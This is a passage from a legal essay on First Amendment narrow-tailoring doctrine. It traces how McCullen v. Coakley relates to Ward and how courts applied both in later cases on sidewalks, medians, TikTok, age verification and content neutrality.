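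Chief Justice Roberts matched options that would burden less speech to each of the state's problems. A separate section of the Massachusetts law already banned deliberate obstruction, and the state could add a statute like the federal Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which punishes force, threats and physical obstruction. About a dozen states had done so. For harassment, it could consider an ordinance like New York City's, which made it a crime to follow and harass a person within 15 feet of a clinic. Local traffic ordinances already covered people who blocked driveways. Prosecutors and clinics could also ask judges for injunctions against people who had caused trouble, which would leave everyone else free to speak.

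Massachusetts argued that a crowd can block a door without meaning to. Roberts answered that some localities let the police order such a crowd to disperse and keep it from reassembling nearby for a time. In *Boos v. Barry*, the Court had struck down a ban on critical signs near embassies but upheld a similar dispersal law.

The law also covered more places and times than the evidence of congestion the state cited, which mostly concerned the Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. Massachusetts had no evidence that large crowds regularly gathered at its other clinics, or in Boston at other times, yet it had created 35-foot zones around every clinic throughout business hours.

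The state replied that it had tried other approaches and they had not worked, but Roberts found little evidence that it had tried them. The state could not cite any prosecution under its other laws in at least the previous 17 years, and the most recent injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. He concluded that Massachusetts had not shown that it "seriously undertook to address the problem with less intrusive tools," or that it had considered methods that worked elsewhere.

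This answer was weaker on the six-foot rule, which was milder than the 35-foot zones. Massachusetts had evidence that the rule had failed. It had been in place for seven years, and the state's police captain and attorney general had both testified that it was nearly impossible to enforce. Roberts mentioned that history but never explained separately why it fell short. The best explanation is that one failed alternative did not excuse the state from trying the others, especially the ordinary obstruction laws, which did not require an officer to judge distances in a crowd.

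Massachusetts also said that prosecutions and injunctions were impractical because the problem was widespread and officers would have to prove that people had obstructed a clinic deliberately. Roberts replied that the state's own evidence showed the problem was not widespread. Evans had testified that his officers knew "all the players" outside the Boston clinic, and Coakley had video. He reasoned that officials who could gather that much evidence for legislators could also gather it for a judge. To prove intent, an officer needed only to order a person to move and see whether the person refused.

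The remaining argument was Evans's remark that a fixed zone would make policing easier. Roberts agreed but said this was not enough. He wrote that a government defending a neutral rule must prove that "alternative measures that burden substantially less speech would fail" to serve its interests, "not simply that the chosen route is easier." *Ward* contained no such sentence. Massachusetts had not met this requirement, so the Court did not need to decide whether the counselors still had ample other ways to communicate.

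### The polling-place case

Massachusetts had a supporting precedent in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that banned seeking votes and displaying or handing out campaign material within 100 feet of a polling place. The law was content-based because it applied only to campaign speech, but four justices concluded that it passed strict scrutiny. Justice Antonin Scalia supplied the fifth vote on the ground that the area around a polling place is not a traditional public forum. Because the four justices were not a majority, the case is consistent with Thomas's later statement in *Paxton* that the Court had only once held that a law both triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it.

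Tennessee's own supreme court thought the zone was unnecessary because the state already had laws against interfering with elections and intimidating voters. The four justices disagreed because such laws deal with only the most blatant attempts. Roberts explained in *McCullen* why the same reasoning did not help Massachusetts. Voter intimidation and election fraud are hard to detect, and Tennessee law generally kept police away from the polls so that they would not seem to be pressuring voters, so much interference would go unnoticed. Obstruction outside a clinic, by contrast, is "anything but subtle," and the police were already there.

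The comparison suggests that a government can show a milder measure would fail by explaining why officials would miss the misconduct until too late, or could not identify who was responsible. It may not always need proof from experience. The four justices in *Burson* wrote that a state did not have to prove empirically that its zone fitted the problem perfectly. Legislatures could respond to potential problems in elections "with foresight" if the response was reasonable and did not significantly impinge on constitutional rights. But the justices were writing about the right to vote, and they relied on a long consensus among all 50 states that polling places needed some restricted zone. By contrast, Massachusetts was the only state anyone had identified with a fixed zone around its clinics.

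Oddly, a content-based law survived strict scrutiny while a content-neutral law failed intermediate scrutiny. The level of scrutiny determines what the government must prove, but a government with a good explanation for rejecting milder measures can do better under strict scrutiny than one with no explanation does under intermediate scrutiny.

### The justices who did not join Roberts

All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the Massachusetts law was invalid, but only Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined Roberts's opinion.

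Scalia, joined by Kennedy and Thomas, thought the law was content-based. He argued that a blanket ban on using sidewalks where people are likely to talk about one controversial subject is a ban on that subject, and he asked whether the majority would also call a law closing the streets around a Republican National Convention content-neutral. Roberts thought the evidence that only one clinic had a crowding problem, on Saturday mornings, showed that the law fitted its purpose badly, but Scalia thought it showed that preventing crowding was not the purpose.

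Scalia believed the legislature wanted to spare patients from speech they did not want to hear. The earlier six-foot rule had openly served that aim, which the Court had accepted as neutral in *Hill*. Scalia thought the Court should overrule *Hill*, and suggested that Roberts might already have done so implicitly by saying that listeners' reactions cannot justify a neutral law. Scalia's evidence of motive is somewhat persuasive, but the 2007 testimony also supports a more ordinary explanation, that the police wanted a line they could enforce and legislators drew the same line everywhere. Under Roberts's tailoring analysis, a court can strike down such a law without deciding which explanation is true.

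Justice Samuel Alito focused on the exemption for clinic employees. Under it, a counselor who entered the zone and told a patient that the clinic would not give her good information would commit a crime, while an employee who promised her honest answers on the clinic's instructions would not. Alito thought this was plainly viewpoint discrimination, even if no clinic had yet given such instructions. He added that if the law had been neutral, he would have agreed that it burdened more speech than necessary.

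Roberts had five votes for his reasoning on tailoring and a sixth for his conclusion. Scalia suspected he would agree too, but he declined to take part in what he called a "specious unanimity." Kennedy, who had written *Ward*, joined Scalia's opinion and so did not say whether Roberts was reading *Ward* correctly.

### Is McCullen consistent with Ward?

The wording of the two opinions is mostly consistent. In *Ward*, the Supreme Court said that a neutral rule is not invalid merely because of "some imaginable alternative that might be less burdensome on speech." In *McCullen*, Roberts required the government to address alternatives that burden *substantially* less speech. Suppose a 33-foot zone would keep a clinic's doorway as clear as a 35-foot zone. The smaller zone is less restrictive, but it would free so little speech that the state could reject it under either opinion. Now suppose the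 police could keep the doorway just as clear by dispersing crowds on Saturday mornings. Closing the sidewalk for the rest of the week would then burden substantially more speech than necessary, which *Ward* also forbids.

On this reading, *McCullen* requires the government to prove that it has stayed within the limit Kennedy stated. It also answers Marshall's complaint that courts could not tell how much speech a rule needed to burden unless they could examine other ways of solving the problem, since Roberts examined them.

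The bandshell rule would probably survive *McCullen*. The trial judge found that it hardly affected what performers could do, so no alternative could have burdened them substantially less. New York also tried monitoring and citations in 1984, without success. *McCullen* would help musicians more if the city capped the volume so low that only the first ten rows could hear. Under footnote 7 of *Ward*, they had little basis to challenge such a cap, but they could now insist that the city show why a much higher cap would not protect the neighbors.

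Roberts's reliance on Saturday mornings is consistent with Kennedy's instruction to judge a rule by the overall problem, not by its effect in one challenger's case. Roberts compared the zones at all the clinics with the trouble at all the clinics, and found that most of the zones had little crowding to prevent. The appeals court in Washington had reasoned similarly in a 1992 case that Tasso describes. The Park Service had banned leafleting around the Vietnam Veterans Memorial to keep the area tranquil. A man handed out religious leaflets on sidewalks beside busy streets, out of sight of the memorial. The court ruled for him because the Park Service had not shown that its interest in tranquility extended to those sidewalks.

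The two opinions are harder to reconcile on deference. Kennedy wrote that a rule's validity does not depend on whether a judge agrees with officials about the best method, or about "the degree to which those interests should be promoted." Roberts left this out, along with the sentence from *Albertini* under which a rule is narrowly tailored if the government's interest would be served less effectively without it. Kennedy also reversed the Second Circuit, which had faulted New York for not showing that volume-limiting devices were infeasible, whereas Roberts himself faulted Massachusetts for a similar omission.

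The facts explain part of the difference. The counselors bore a heavy burden, compared with a slight one for the musicians. The alternatives in *McCullen* were also laws already in force in Massachusetts or elsewhere, while the Second Circuit had partly relied on a device that nobody had shown would work. These differences could support a rule that a government must justify rejecting a milder measure only if its own law seriously burdens speech and the measure is more than a proposal. That rule would be sensible, but Roberts did not state it. His sentence refers to "alternative measures" generally, so a later court could apply it to proposals that exist only in a challenger's brief.

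Roberts also left unclear how well an alternative has to work. He wrote in one place of options that could serve the state's interests "just as well," and in another of approaches that "appear capable of serving" them. The difference matters in the earlier example of a harsh noise rule that cuts complaints by 92 percent and a much milder one that cuts them by 90 percent. The city may keep the harsh rule if the milder one must work just as well, but it probably loses if the milder one only has to be capable of serving the city's interest. *Ward* supports the city, because it lets officials decide how much quiet they want. But in *McCullen*, Roberts gave little weight to the fact that a painted line any officer can enforce will often prevent more obstruction than a law that requires proof of intent.

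Chief Justice Roberts did not say exactly what evidence would satisfy the new requirement. He criticized Massachusetts for not seriously using the tools it had, which suggests that a government should try them first. He also criticized it for not showing that it had considered other jurisdictions' methods, which suggests that studying some alternatives may be enough. Massachusetts could have done both, since clinics had faced obstruction for decades. But a state regulating AI to prevent a disaster that has never happened has no failed prosecutions to cite, and Roberts did not say in *McCullen* whether it could rely on expert predictions instead.

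### What still separates the test from strict scrutiny

After *McCullen*, a government defending a neutral law has to discuss alternatives, as it does under strict scrutiny, but it has fewer of them to rebut. Suppose Massachusetts had spent several years prosecuting obstruction and dispersing crowds outside the Boston clinic, had kept records showing that patients still could not get in, and had then created a 20-foot zone on Saturday mornings only. If the counselors proved that an 18-foot zone would work equally well, the law would fail strict scrutiny, but under *McCullen* the state could concede the point and still win because the two-foot difference is not substantial.

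The state could also choose among different kinds of rules. If limiting the number of people near the door would clear it as well as the zone does and restrict about as much speech, the legislature could pick either one. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to pick whichever restricted less speech, even if the difference was small and hard to measure.

This freedom helps the government much less when the obvious alternative is far milder than the law. If a state bans an activity outright and a challenger proposes punishing only those who cause harm, the alternative would usually allow much more speech. The state would then have to show, under either strict or intermediate scrutiny, that punishment afterward would not work.

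## How courts have combined the two rulings since 2014

Roberts did not say in *McCullen* whether a government can defend a law with predictions. In two 1990s rulings on cable television, the Supreme Court had already considered how far judges should trust such predictions. Since *McCullen*, several appeals courts have made cities explain why milder measures would not work. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld two laws under intermediate scrutiny without making the government prove that the alternatives would fail.

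### What Turner allows

In 1992, Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Legislators feared that the companies would otherwise drop the stations, which competed with them for advertising. They feared that many stations would then close and that households without cable would have less to watch. The companies objected that the law took channels away from programs they preferred to carry.

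In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Court concluded that the law was content-neutral. Justice Kennedy, who had written *Ward* five years earlier, repeated that such a law need not be the least restrictive means. In a part of his opinion that three other justices joined, he told judges to give "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress," because legislators often have to forecast events without complete evidence. The Court relied on that passage in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

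In 1994, the Court deferred to Congress but still did not uphold the cable law. Kennedy and the three justices who joined him thought the government had too little evidence that local stations were in real danger. They also wanted to know how much cable programming the law would displace and whether less restrictive measures would work. The Court sent the case back, and the parties spent another 18 months collecting evidence.

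With that evidence, the Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four. Kennedy asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether its forecast was correct. The burden had turned out to be small, since more than 90 percent of cable systems had dropped no programming to comply. Kennedy also explained why Congress could reasonably have found each of several alternatives inadequate, including subsidies for stations and a switch that would let viewers change from cable to an antenna.

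Under *Turner*, a government may rely on predictions if it has a substantial record to support them. But Congress had held years of hearings on cable television before it acted, and the local governments that lost under *McCullen* had usually done much less.

### Traffic medians and clinic doors

Robert Reynolds, a homeless man in Henrico County, Virginia, supported himself by asking drivers for donations, according to Justia's case summary, *Reynolds v. Middleton, No. 13-2389 (4th Cir. 2015)* (2015). The county already prohibited soliciting while standing in the roadway. It then amended the ordinance to also prohibit sitting on a median with a sign asking for money or work, Farb (2015) explains in a note for the University of North Carolina's School of Government. A trial judge upheld the ordinance without holding a trial.

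In *Robert Reynolds v. Douglas Middleton*, Chief Judge Traxler (2015) set that decision aside for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. The ordinance applied to every county road, but the evidence showed at most a problem at busy intersections in the western part of the county. The court's other main criticism of the county, quoted on FindLaw, was that there was "no evidence showing that it ever tried to use the available alternatives." The court sent the case back rather than strike the ordinance down. Farb notes that this was so the county could offer evidence that it had tried the alternatives.

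Seven months later, the First Circuit considered a similar ordinance in *Cutting v. City of Portland, Maine* (2015). The same court had upheld the Massachusetts buffer zones before the Supreme Court reversed it. Judge Barron wrote that Portland's police chief had called an increase in panhandling on medians a "public safety emergency." The city council then made it illegal to stand, sit or stay on any median except while crossing the street. The police enforced the ordinance against five people, all of them panhandlers.

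The chief's testimony at trial weakened the city's case. He agreed that most reported incidents occurred at a handful of intersections. He had warned the council about medians eight inches wide, but he admitted that the figure was "a pure guesstimate" and that most of the city's medians were probably wider. The ban covered a grassy median with a park bench and another 50 feet wide in places. The chief could not recall a safety problem with anyone holding a political sign. The city knew of only one case since 2008 in which a driver had hit someone on a median, and that person was a cyclist crossing the road, which the ordinance allowed.

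Portland argued that its existing laws against blocking traffic and disorderly conduct were "reactive, rather than proactive," because an officer had to see the offense and sometimes give a warning first. Barron replied that the city could have removed the warning requirement, or limited the ban to nighttime, icy weather or the narrowest medians. He faulted the city because it "did not try -- or adequately explain why it did not try" such measures. A city in the First Circuit can therefore defend a law by giving a good explanation for not trying alternatives, while the Fourth Circuit had emphasized actual attempts.

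The word "reactive" could describe almost any rule that punishes people after they cause harm, and a government that wants to prevent accidents will often make Portland's argument. Barron did not reject prevention as an aim. Portland lost because it banned speech on medians where it had no evidence of danger, including some that a city official conceded were safe.

The Third Circuit dealt with the size of the burden more directly in *Bruni v. City of Pittsburgh*. Pittsburgh had banned congregating, patrolling, picketing and demonstrating within 15 feet of the entrance to a hospital or clinic. A trial judge dismissed anti-abortion counselors' free speech claim before hearing evidence, but the Third Circuit revived it in 2016. The zones were less than half as wide as those in Massachusetts, but the counselors alleged that they too had lost the chance to speak quietly with patients. If that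 was true, the city had to show that substantially less restrictive measures had failed, or that it had examined them closely and had good reason to reject them.

In 2019, with the evidence complete, the same court upheld the ordinance. It read the four prohibited activities to exclude calm one-on-one conversation, so counselors could speak with patients inside the zone. That interpretation removed most of the burden on speech, and the court held that the city no longer had to prove it had tried or considered the alternatives.

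The court excused Pittsburgh altogether because the burden was light. This is a sensible way to combine *Ward* and *McCullen*, because no alternative can restrict substantially less speech than a law that barely restricts any.

These cases concerned streets and sidewalks, where speakers have especially strong rights because the public has long debated there. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court applied *McCullen* to a law about the internet. North Carolina had made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social media sites open to minors. Kennedy, writing for the Court, assumed the law was content-neutral and cited *McCullen* in concluding that the state had not shown it needed such a sweeping ban. He suggested a state could instead forbid offenders from contacting minors. He also compared social media to streets and parks, so a government could still argue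 that *McCullen* applies only to places of that kind.

### TikTok and the alternatives that failed in negotiation

TikTok, an app for short videos, had more than 170 million American users in 2024. Its parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, where the law requires it to assist the government's intelligence work. Congress made it illegal for companies to distribute or maintain the app in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of it. TikTok argued that a sale within the law's 270-day deadline was not commercially feasible. The government did not contest this, so the law amounted to a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in an unsigned opinion on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing the case.

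The Court did not decide whether the law had to pass any First Amendment test. It assumed that heightened scrutiny applied and asked whether the law would survive. The law regulated who could control a company, and TikTok could not cite a case in which the justices had treated such a rule as a direct restriction on speech. The Court had sometimes applied heightened scrutiny to laws that regulate something other than speech but fall disproportionately on speakers. It had never clearly explained when it would do so, and it did not in this case. Justice Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied, because TikTok selects and arranges videos and the law barred others from distributing the result.

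The Court had two reasons for treating the law as content-neutral. The law applied to TikTok because of who controlled the app, and the company could not avoid it by changing the videos. Congress also wanted to keep the Chinese government from collecting data on Americans, a goal unrelated to the videos' content. The Court thought TikTok's size, data collection and foreign control justified separate treatment, although legislators sometimes single out a speaker because they dislike the speaker's message. The Court added that a law aimed at any other speaker would require its own analysis.

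TikTok had a good argument that at least one provision was content-based, because the law exempted companies whose apps were mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel. The Court avoided the issue because the exemption was part of a separate procedure that let the president designate other apps. Congress had named TikTok in the statute, and TikTok challenged the law only as applied to itself.

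The government's second reason for the law was its fear that China would secretly alter which videos TikTok recommended to Americans. This reason is much harder to describe as content-neutral, because the harm comes from what people see. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral and wrote that one person's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion."

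The Court did not decide which test applies to a law with one neutral justification and one that depends on content. It used the standard TikTok proposed, whether Congress would have passed the law for the neutral reason alone, and was satisfied that it would have. A House committee report had dealt overwhelmingly with data, no legislator appeared to dispute the risk, and the bill passed by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. Even after a sale, the law would have stopped TikTok from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, which looks like a rule about content. But the government explained that ByteDance trained the algorithm on American users' data, so the provision also protected the data.

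TikTok accepted that the government had a good reason to keep data on Americans from China, but argued that China was unlikely to get the data through TikTok because China had better ways of spying. The Court rejected this argument, relying on *Turner* to hold that Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had never used ByteDance in this way. The record contained evidence of years of Chinese efforts to collect data on Americans. The Court also gave the government more deference because the case involved national security and foreign policy.

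TikTok argued that instead of banning the app, Congress could have required the company to disclose the risks, restricted data sharing, adopted a security agreement that ByteDance had proposed, or used the general procedure for designating dangerous apps. Without evaluating these alternatives individually, the Court wrote that they "do not alter our tailoring analysis," because the government has latitude in deciding how to solve a problem. It also quoted the sentence from *Albertini* that Roberts had left out of *McCullen*.

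The *TikTok* opinion mentions *McCullen* only to distinguish it. The Court wrote that the government had not ignored "less restrictive approaches already proven effective," whereas Massachusetts had failed to consider measures that other jurisdictions had used successfully. This demands less than Roberts did in 2014, when he required the government to prove that less restrictive alternatives would fail. Under *TikTok*, a government risks losing if it overlooks a measure that has worked, but an untried alternative counts for much less.

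The government could probably have met the original requirement anyway. Executive branch officials had negotiated with ByteDance throughout 2021 and 2022 and concluded that its proposed agreement would not reduce the risk enough. Gorsuch discussed several alternatives himself. Warnings would not protect the people in users' contact lists, who had never agreed to share anything. Criminal penalties for sending data abroad would not deter Chinese agents, and TikTok's software was so large and complex that officials might be unable to detect violations. Enforcement might also require the government to monitor Americans' data.

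Officials had not tried these measures, but Gorsuch relied on reasons to expect that violations would go unnoticed or be punished too late. Roberts had accepted a similar explanation for the restricted zones around polling places. A light burden cannot explain why TikTok lost, because the Court acknowledged that an effective ban on the app burdened its users "in a non-trivial way," although it noted that the ban would end if ByteDance gave up control.

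### Age checks and the filters that might have worked

Five months later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court considered Texas's age-check law. The law looks content-based because it applies only to websites with a large share of sexual material. Justice Thomas conceded that the law targeted this material because of what it communicates, but the Court still applied intermediate scrutiny.

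Thomas started from the principle that the First Amendment does not protect a minor's access to material that is obscene for minors, so a state may keep it from them. In his view, that power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. Texas requires proof of age for alcohol, fireworks and tattoos, and most states require it from people who buy pornography in a shop. Adults have a right to see the material, but Thomas concluded that they have no right to see it without proving their age. He considered the burden the age check places on adults a side effect of regulating something the First Amendment does not protect, and compared it to the burden that the draft-card law placed on David O'Brien.

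Justice Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, rejected this comparison. A man who destroyed his draft card in private, with no message, broke the same law as O'Brien, but the Texas law applied only to communication, and only because of what it depicted. She also considered the argument circular because Thomas concluded that age checks do not directly burden adults' rights by defining those rights as subject to the checks.

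The two justices also disagreed about precedent. Kagan cited four cases, on telephone messages, cable channels and websites, in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws that protected minors but also restricted adults. Thomas answered that those laws banned speech between adults, while Texas only required adults to prove their age. But the cable law had let channels show the restricted programs from ten at night until six in the morning, and the Court had said that a content-based burden must pass the same test as a content-based ban. The Cato Institute's essay *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also objects to giving bans and burdens different levels of scrutiny. Kagan had the stronger argument on precedent. Thomas's best argument was a practical one, that strict scrutiny might have endangered age checks in shops, which nobody in the case considered unconstitutional.

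The ruling on incidental burdens may not reach far. According to *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a *Harvard Law Review* commentary, the Court departed from clear precedent, but no other kind of content is protected for adults and unprotected for minors. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*, made a similar point about the decision's scope while the Court was considering a Mississippi law on age checks and parental consent online. A state cannot easily use Thomas's reasoning to defend restrictions on speech that both adults and children have a right to receive.

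Thomas's treatment of alternatives could matter more widely, because he presented it as ordinary intermediate scrutiny. Besides filtering software, the challengers proposed requiring internet providers to block adult material unless a household asked for it. Thomas saw no need to decide whether either measure would work as well as age checks. In his view, Texas had to meet two requirements from *Ward*. It had to show that it would protect children less effectively without the law, and that no substantial part of the burden on adults failed to serve this aim.

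If filters burdened substantially less speech than the law, *McCullen* would seem to require Texas to show that they would fail, but Thomas let the law stand even assuming they would succeed. He cited *McCullen* only for its definition of strict scrutiny. Roberts, who had written *McCullen*, joined Thomas's opinion without comment. The dissent did not rely on *McCullen* either, although Kagan and Sotomayor had both joined it. Kagan accepted Thomas's account of what intermediate scrutiny requires but objected to his using that test at all.

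The Third Circuit's approach in *Bruni* offers one way to reconcile the two cases. Thomas called proof of age a "modest burden" and noted that gambling and alcohol websites already used the same methods. If the burden was modest, it could not have been substantially greater than the burden of filters, so Texas did not have to show that filters would fail.

But the Court did not measure the burden carefully enough for this explanation to be fully convincing. Kagan pointed out that adults might stay away from a website for fear that hackers would expose their viewing habits. Age checks cost the websites at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors, according to the trial judge, and Texas itself said that one major operator had left the state. Thomas left open whether websites had to check ages for all their content or only the sexual material, and whether "harmful to minors" meant harmful to a toddler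 or to a 17-year-old. He reasoned that the challengers had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to defeat the whole law. That answers a facial challenge well, but it does not show that the burden was light.

### How much of McCullen applies elsewhere?

A government defending a law that does not regulate sidewalks can make a good case that *McCullen* hardly affects it. In two 2025 cases about laws that did not close streets or parks to speakers, the Supreme Court applied *Ward*'s test. In *TikTok*, it described *McCullen* as a case about a state that had overlooked measures already working elsewhere. In *Paxton*, it upheld a law even while assuming that a less restrictive measure would work. On this reading, a government has to rebut alternatives only when its law seriously burdens speech and a proven alternative exists.

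A challenger can answer that Roberts began his sentence with "To meet the requirement of narrow tailoring," and made no exception for laws about other places. Intermediate scrutiny always requires narrow tailoring. The Court also relied on *McCullen* in *Packingham*, which had nothing to do with sidewalks. In *TikTok*, the justices explained why the government had done better than Massachusetts did in *McCullen*, which would have been unnecessary if that case applied only to sidewalks. Both of the 2025 cases were also unusual. *TikTok* concerned national security, and the Court decided it after a week of deliberation and warned that the opinion should be read narrowly. *Paxton* concerned speech that is only partly protected. Appeals courts must follow *McCullen* until the Supreme Court overrules it, which it has not done.

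The requirement probably applies beyond sidewalks, as the challenger argues, though the government is probably right that it can meet the requirement without testing every alternative. The results in all these cases except *Paxton* fit a fairly simple rule. If a law burdens speech heavily, the government must have considered the obvious milder measures and must have good reasons, supported by evidence, for thinking them inadequate. The federal government had such reasons in *TikTok*, but Henrico County and Portland did not. *Paxton* fits the rule only if age checks are a light burden. If they are a heavy one, the Court has allowed a state to reject a milder measure that works, and *McCullen* has little force outside public streets and similar places.

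State legislatures may get less deference than Congress did in these cases. In *TikTok*, the Court deferred to the government partly because the case involved foreign policy, which states do not conduct, and the *Turner* rulings concerned a federal law with a very large record. A state can still defend a law with forecasts, but its witnesses need to know more about the danger they predict than Portland's police chief knew about the danger on the city's medians.

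## What makes a law content-based, content-neutral or a rule about conduct

A government can rely on *Ward* only if a court decides that its law is content-neutral. The court must determine whether the law regulates expression, whether its text treats speech differently because of subject or message, and whether the government's reason for the law depends on what the speech communicates. The answers can differ for two people who break the same law.

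### Laws that do not regulate expression

In 1982 a deputy sheriff went undercover at Village Books and News Store, an adult bookstore in Kenmore, New York. He saw customers engaging in sexual acts in view of the proprietor, and at least four times men offered him sex for money. State law required a court to order a one-year closure of any building used for prostitution. The owners argued that closing the store would interfere with their right to sell books there.

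New York's highest court agreed with the owners. It applied the *O'Brien* test and found the closure much broader than necessary, because a judge could order an end to the illegal activity instead. Six justices of the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that *O'Brien* was irrelevant because the sexual activity, unlike burning a draft card in protest, had no element of protected expression. The option of a court order therefore did not matter, since a court asks how closely a law fits its purpose only after deciding that the First Amendment applies.

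In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.*, Chief Justice Burger reasoned that almost every penalty makes it harder for somebody to speak. A person who has to pay damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison cannot give speeches in public. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added in a concurrence that if such effects were enough to trigger First Amendment review, a court would need that review to decide whether police could arrest a newscaster for a traffic violation.

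Burger described two situations in which a penalty does need First Amendment review. In one, the government punishes conduct that has a significant expressive element, as it did when it prosecuted David O'Brien for burning his draft card. In the other, the law regulates something that isn't expressive, but it inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. For example, Minnesota taxed large purchases of ink and newsprint. Buying ink is not speech, but newspapers paid nearly all of the tax, and the Court struck it down in 1983. A fire code doesn't single out speakers in this way because it applies to bookstores and bakeries alike.

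The justices also recognized that officials might use a neutral law as a pretext. O'Connor raised the possibility that a city might close a bookstore as a nuisance because it dislikes the books. Burger wrote that the Kenmore owners might have had a claim of selective prosecution if they had shown such a motive, but they had not tried to show one.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, cited earlier cases to argue that a general law could violate the First Amendment if it unduly penalized speech. Burger answered that the acts punished in those cases, such as trespassing to hand out religious literature, were closely tied to speech. *Arcara* is therefore a strong precedent for a government only when the conduct it punishes is not closely tied to speech.

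### Does the text treat speech differently because of its subject?

Gilbert, Arizona, required permits for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories, and it set different limits for different kinds of message. A sign with an ideological message could be 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. An election sign could be up to 32 square feet in some places, but only around an election. A sign directing people to an event held by a church or other nonprofit could be no larger than six square feet and had to come down within an hour after the event. Good News Community Church owned no building and held services in schools and other places, so its members put up 15 to 20 signs every Saturday to tell people where to go. The town cited the church twice and confiscated one of its signs.

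A federal appeals court considered the town of Gilbert's sign code content-neutral because the town had not adopted it out of disagreement with anyone's message. That court had some support in *Ward*, where Justice Kennedy had written that "the government's purpose is the controlling consideration" in deciding whether a law is neutral. But in the Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), Justice Thomas wrote that a judge must first read the text of the law, a step the appeals court had skipped. If the text treats speech differently because of its topic or message, the law is content-based, even if its purpose is harmless. Thomas explained that *Ward* concerned a rule with neutral text and did not apply to laws like Gilbert's.

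Since *Reed*, courts apply strict scrutiny to a neutral law if the legislature wrote it to suppress a message, and to a content-based law even if the legislature had an innocent reason for it. This was a significant change for governments. The United States had argued to the Court that a law could mention content and still be neutral if the government could justify it without reference to content.

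Thomas started with the text because officials change. A future sign inspector who disliked the church's teachings could use the code to make its services harder to find. In a 1963 case, a state had tried to use its rules against improper solicitation by lawyers to stop the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People from speaking about bringing lawsuits. The state said it only wanted high professional standards, but the Court did not accept that justification.

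A law can be content-based even if it favors no viewpoint. Thomas's example was a ban on using loudspeaker trucks for political speech, which would be content-based even if it treated every party alike. A law that singles out speakers instead of subjects also faces strict scrutiny if the legislature's choice of speakers reflects a preference about content. Thomas thought that a law limiting what newspapers, and only newspapers, could print would still be content-based.

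Gilbert's code failed strict scrutiny easily. The town said it wanted to look attractive and keep drivers safe, but small signs pointing to a church are no uglier or more distracting than large signs about politics. Justice Kagan agreed that the church should win, but wrote separately that the code could not pass intermediate scrutiny or "even the laugh test." She worried that *Reed* would endanger sensible exemptions, such as one allowing "hidden driveway" signs without a permit.

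Austin, Texas, let businesses put digital displays on signs that advertised something on the same property, but not on billboards that advertised something elsewhere. A billboard company sued, and an appeals court ruled that under *Reed* the distinction was content-based because an official had to read a sign to apply it. In the Supreme Court's opinion in *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022), Justice Sotomayor called that interpretation "too extreme." Austin's inspectors read a sign only to find out where the advertised thing was, and the rule applied equally to every topic. She compared it to rules on asking for money. An official has to hear what a person says to know whether the person is asking for a donation, but the Court had upheld a Minnesota rule that confined all such requests at the state fair to fixed locations.

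The billboard company could point to *Reed*, where Thomas had written that a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its "function or purpose." Advertising something located elsewhere is arguably a function. Sotomayor answered that Thomas meant definitions that substitute for naming a subject. For example, Gilbert defined political signs as those "designed to influence the outcome of an election," which describes a purpose but covers the same signs as the word "political" would.

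A reader can apply this distinction by changing the topic of the speech and keeping everything else the same. If the owner of an Austin billboard replaces an ad for a bakery across town with one for a political rally at the same address, the rule applies in the same way. If the church in Gilbert had replaced the directions on its sign with a statement of its beliefs, the sign could have been more than three times as large.

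The *Austin* decision was close, despite Sotomayor's confidence. Only four other justices joined her opinion, and Thomas, who had written *Reed*, accused them of nullifying its protections. But three of the six justices in the *Reed* majority had joined a separate opinion by Justice Alito listing rules that would remain neutral, including rules that distinguish signs about things on the premises from signs about things elsewhere. Austin's lawyers could therefore reasonably say that *Reed* had already approved the city's distinction.

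Justice Stephen Breyer joined Sotomayor's opinion only because *Reed* was binding. He pointed out that many ordinary rules in American law depend on content, including those on financial disclosures for investors, prescription drug labels and workplace hazard warnings. If courts applied strict scrutiny to all of them, he expected judges to strike down reasonable laws, weaken strict scrutiny to save them, or create a complicated set of exceptions. The Court has recognized exceptions, so a lawyer who reads only a statute's text will overestimate how often strict scrutiny applies.

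### Does the government's reason depend on the message?

A law with neutral text can still be content-based because of its justification. In 1989 Congress made it a crime to burn or mutilate an American flag. The law did not mention protest or disrespect, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Eichman* (1990). As the Court recalled in *Reed*, the text did not explicitly limit expression based on its content, but the government's interest was related to suppressing expression.

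The flag law resembles the law against destroying draft cards, but the two address different harms. Destroying a draft card made it useless to the government whether or not anyone saw. The government wanted to preserve the flag as a symbol, and burning a flag threatens that symbol only if other people see the burning and understand it.

The same reasoning explains Roberts's warning in *McCullen* that a law is not content-neutral if it is meant to prevent listeners' reactions to speech. One useful test is whether the harm would still occur if the audience could not understand the language. Loud music in a foreign language would still wake the neighbors, and a crowd chanting in one would still block a doorway, but a lesson in picking locks does no harm if the students cannot understand it.

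### When the conduct consists of speaking

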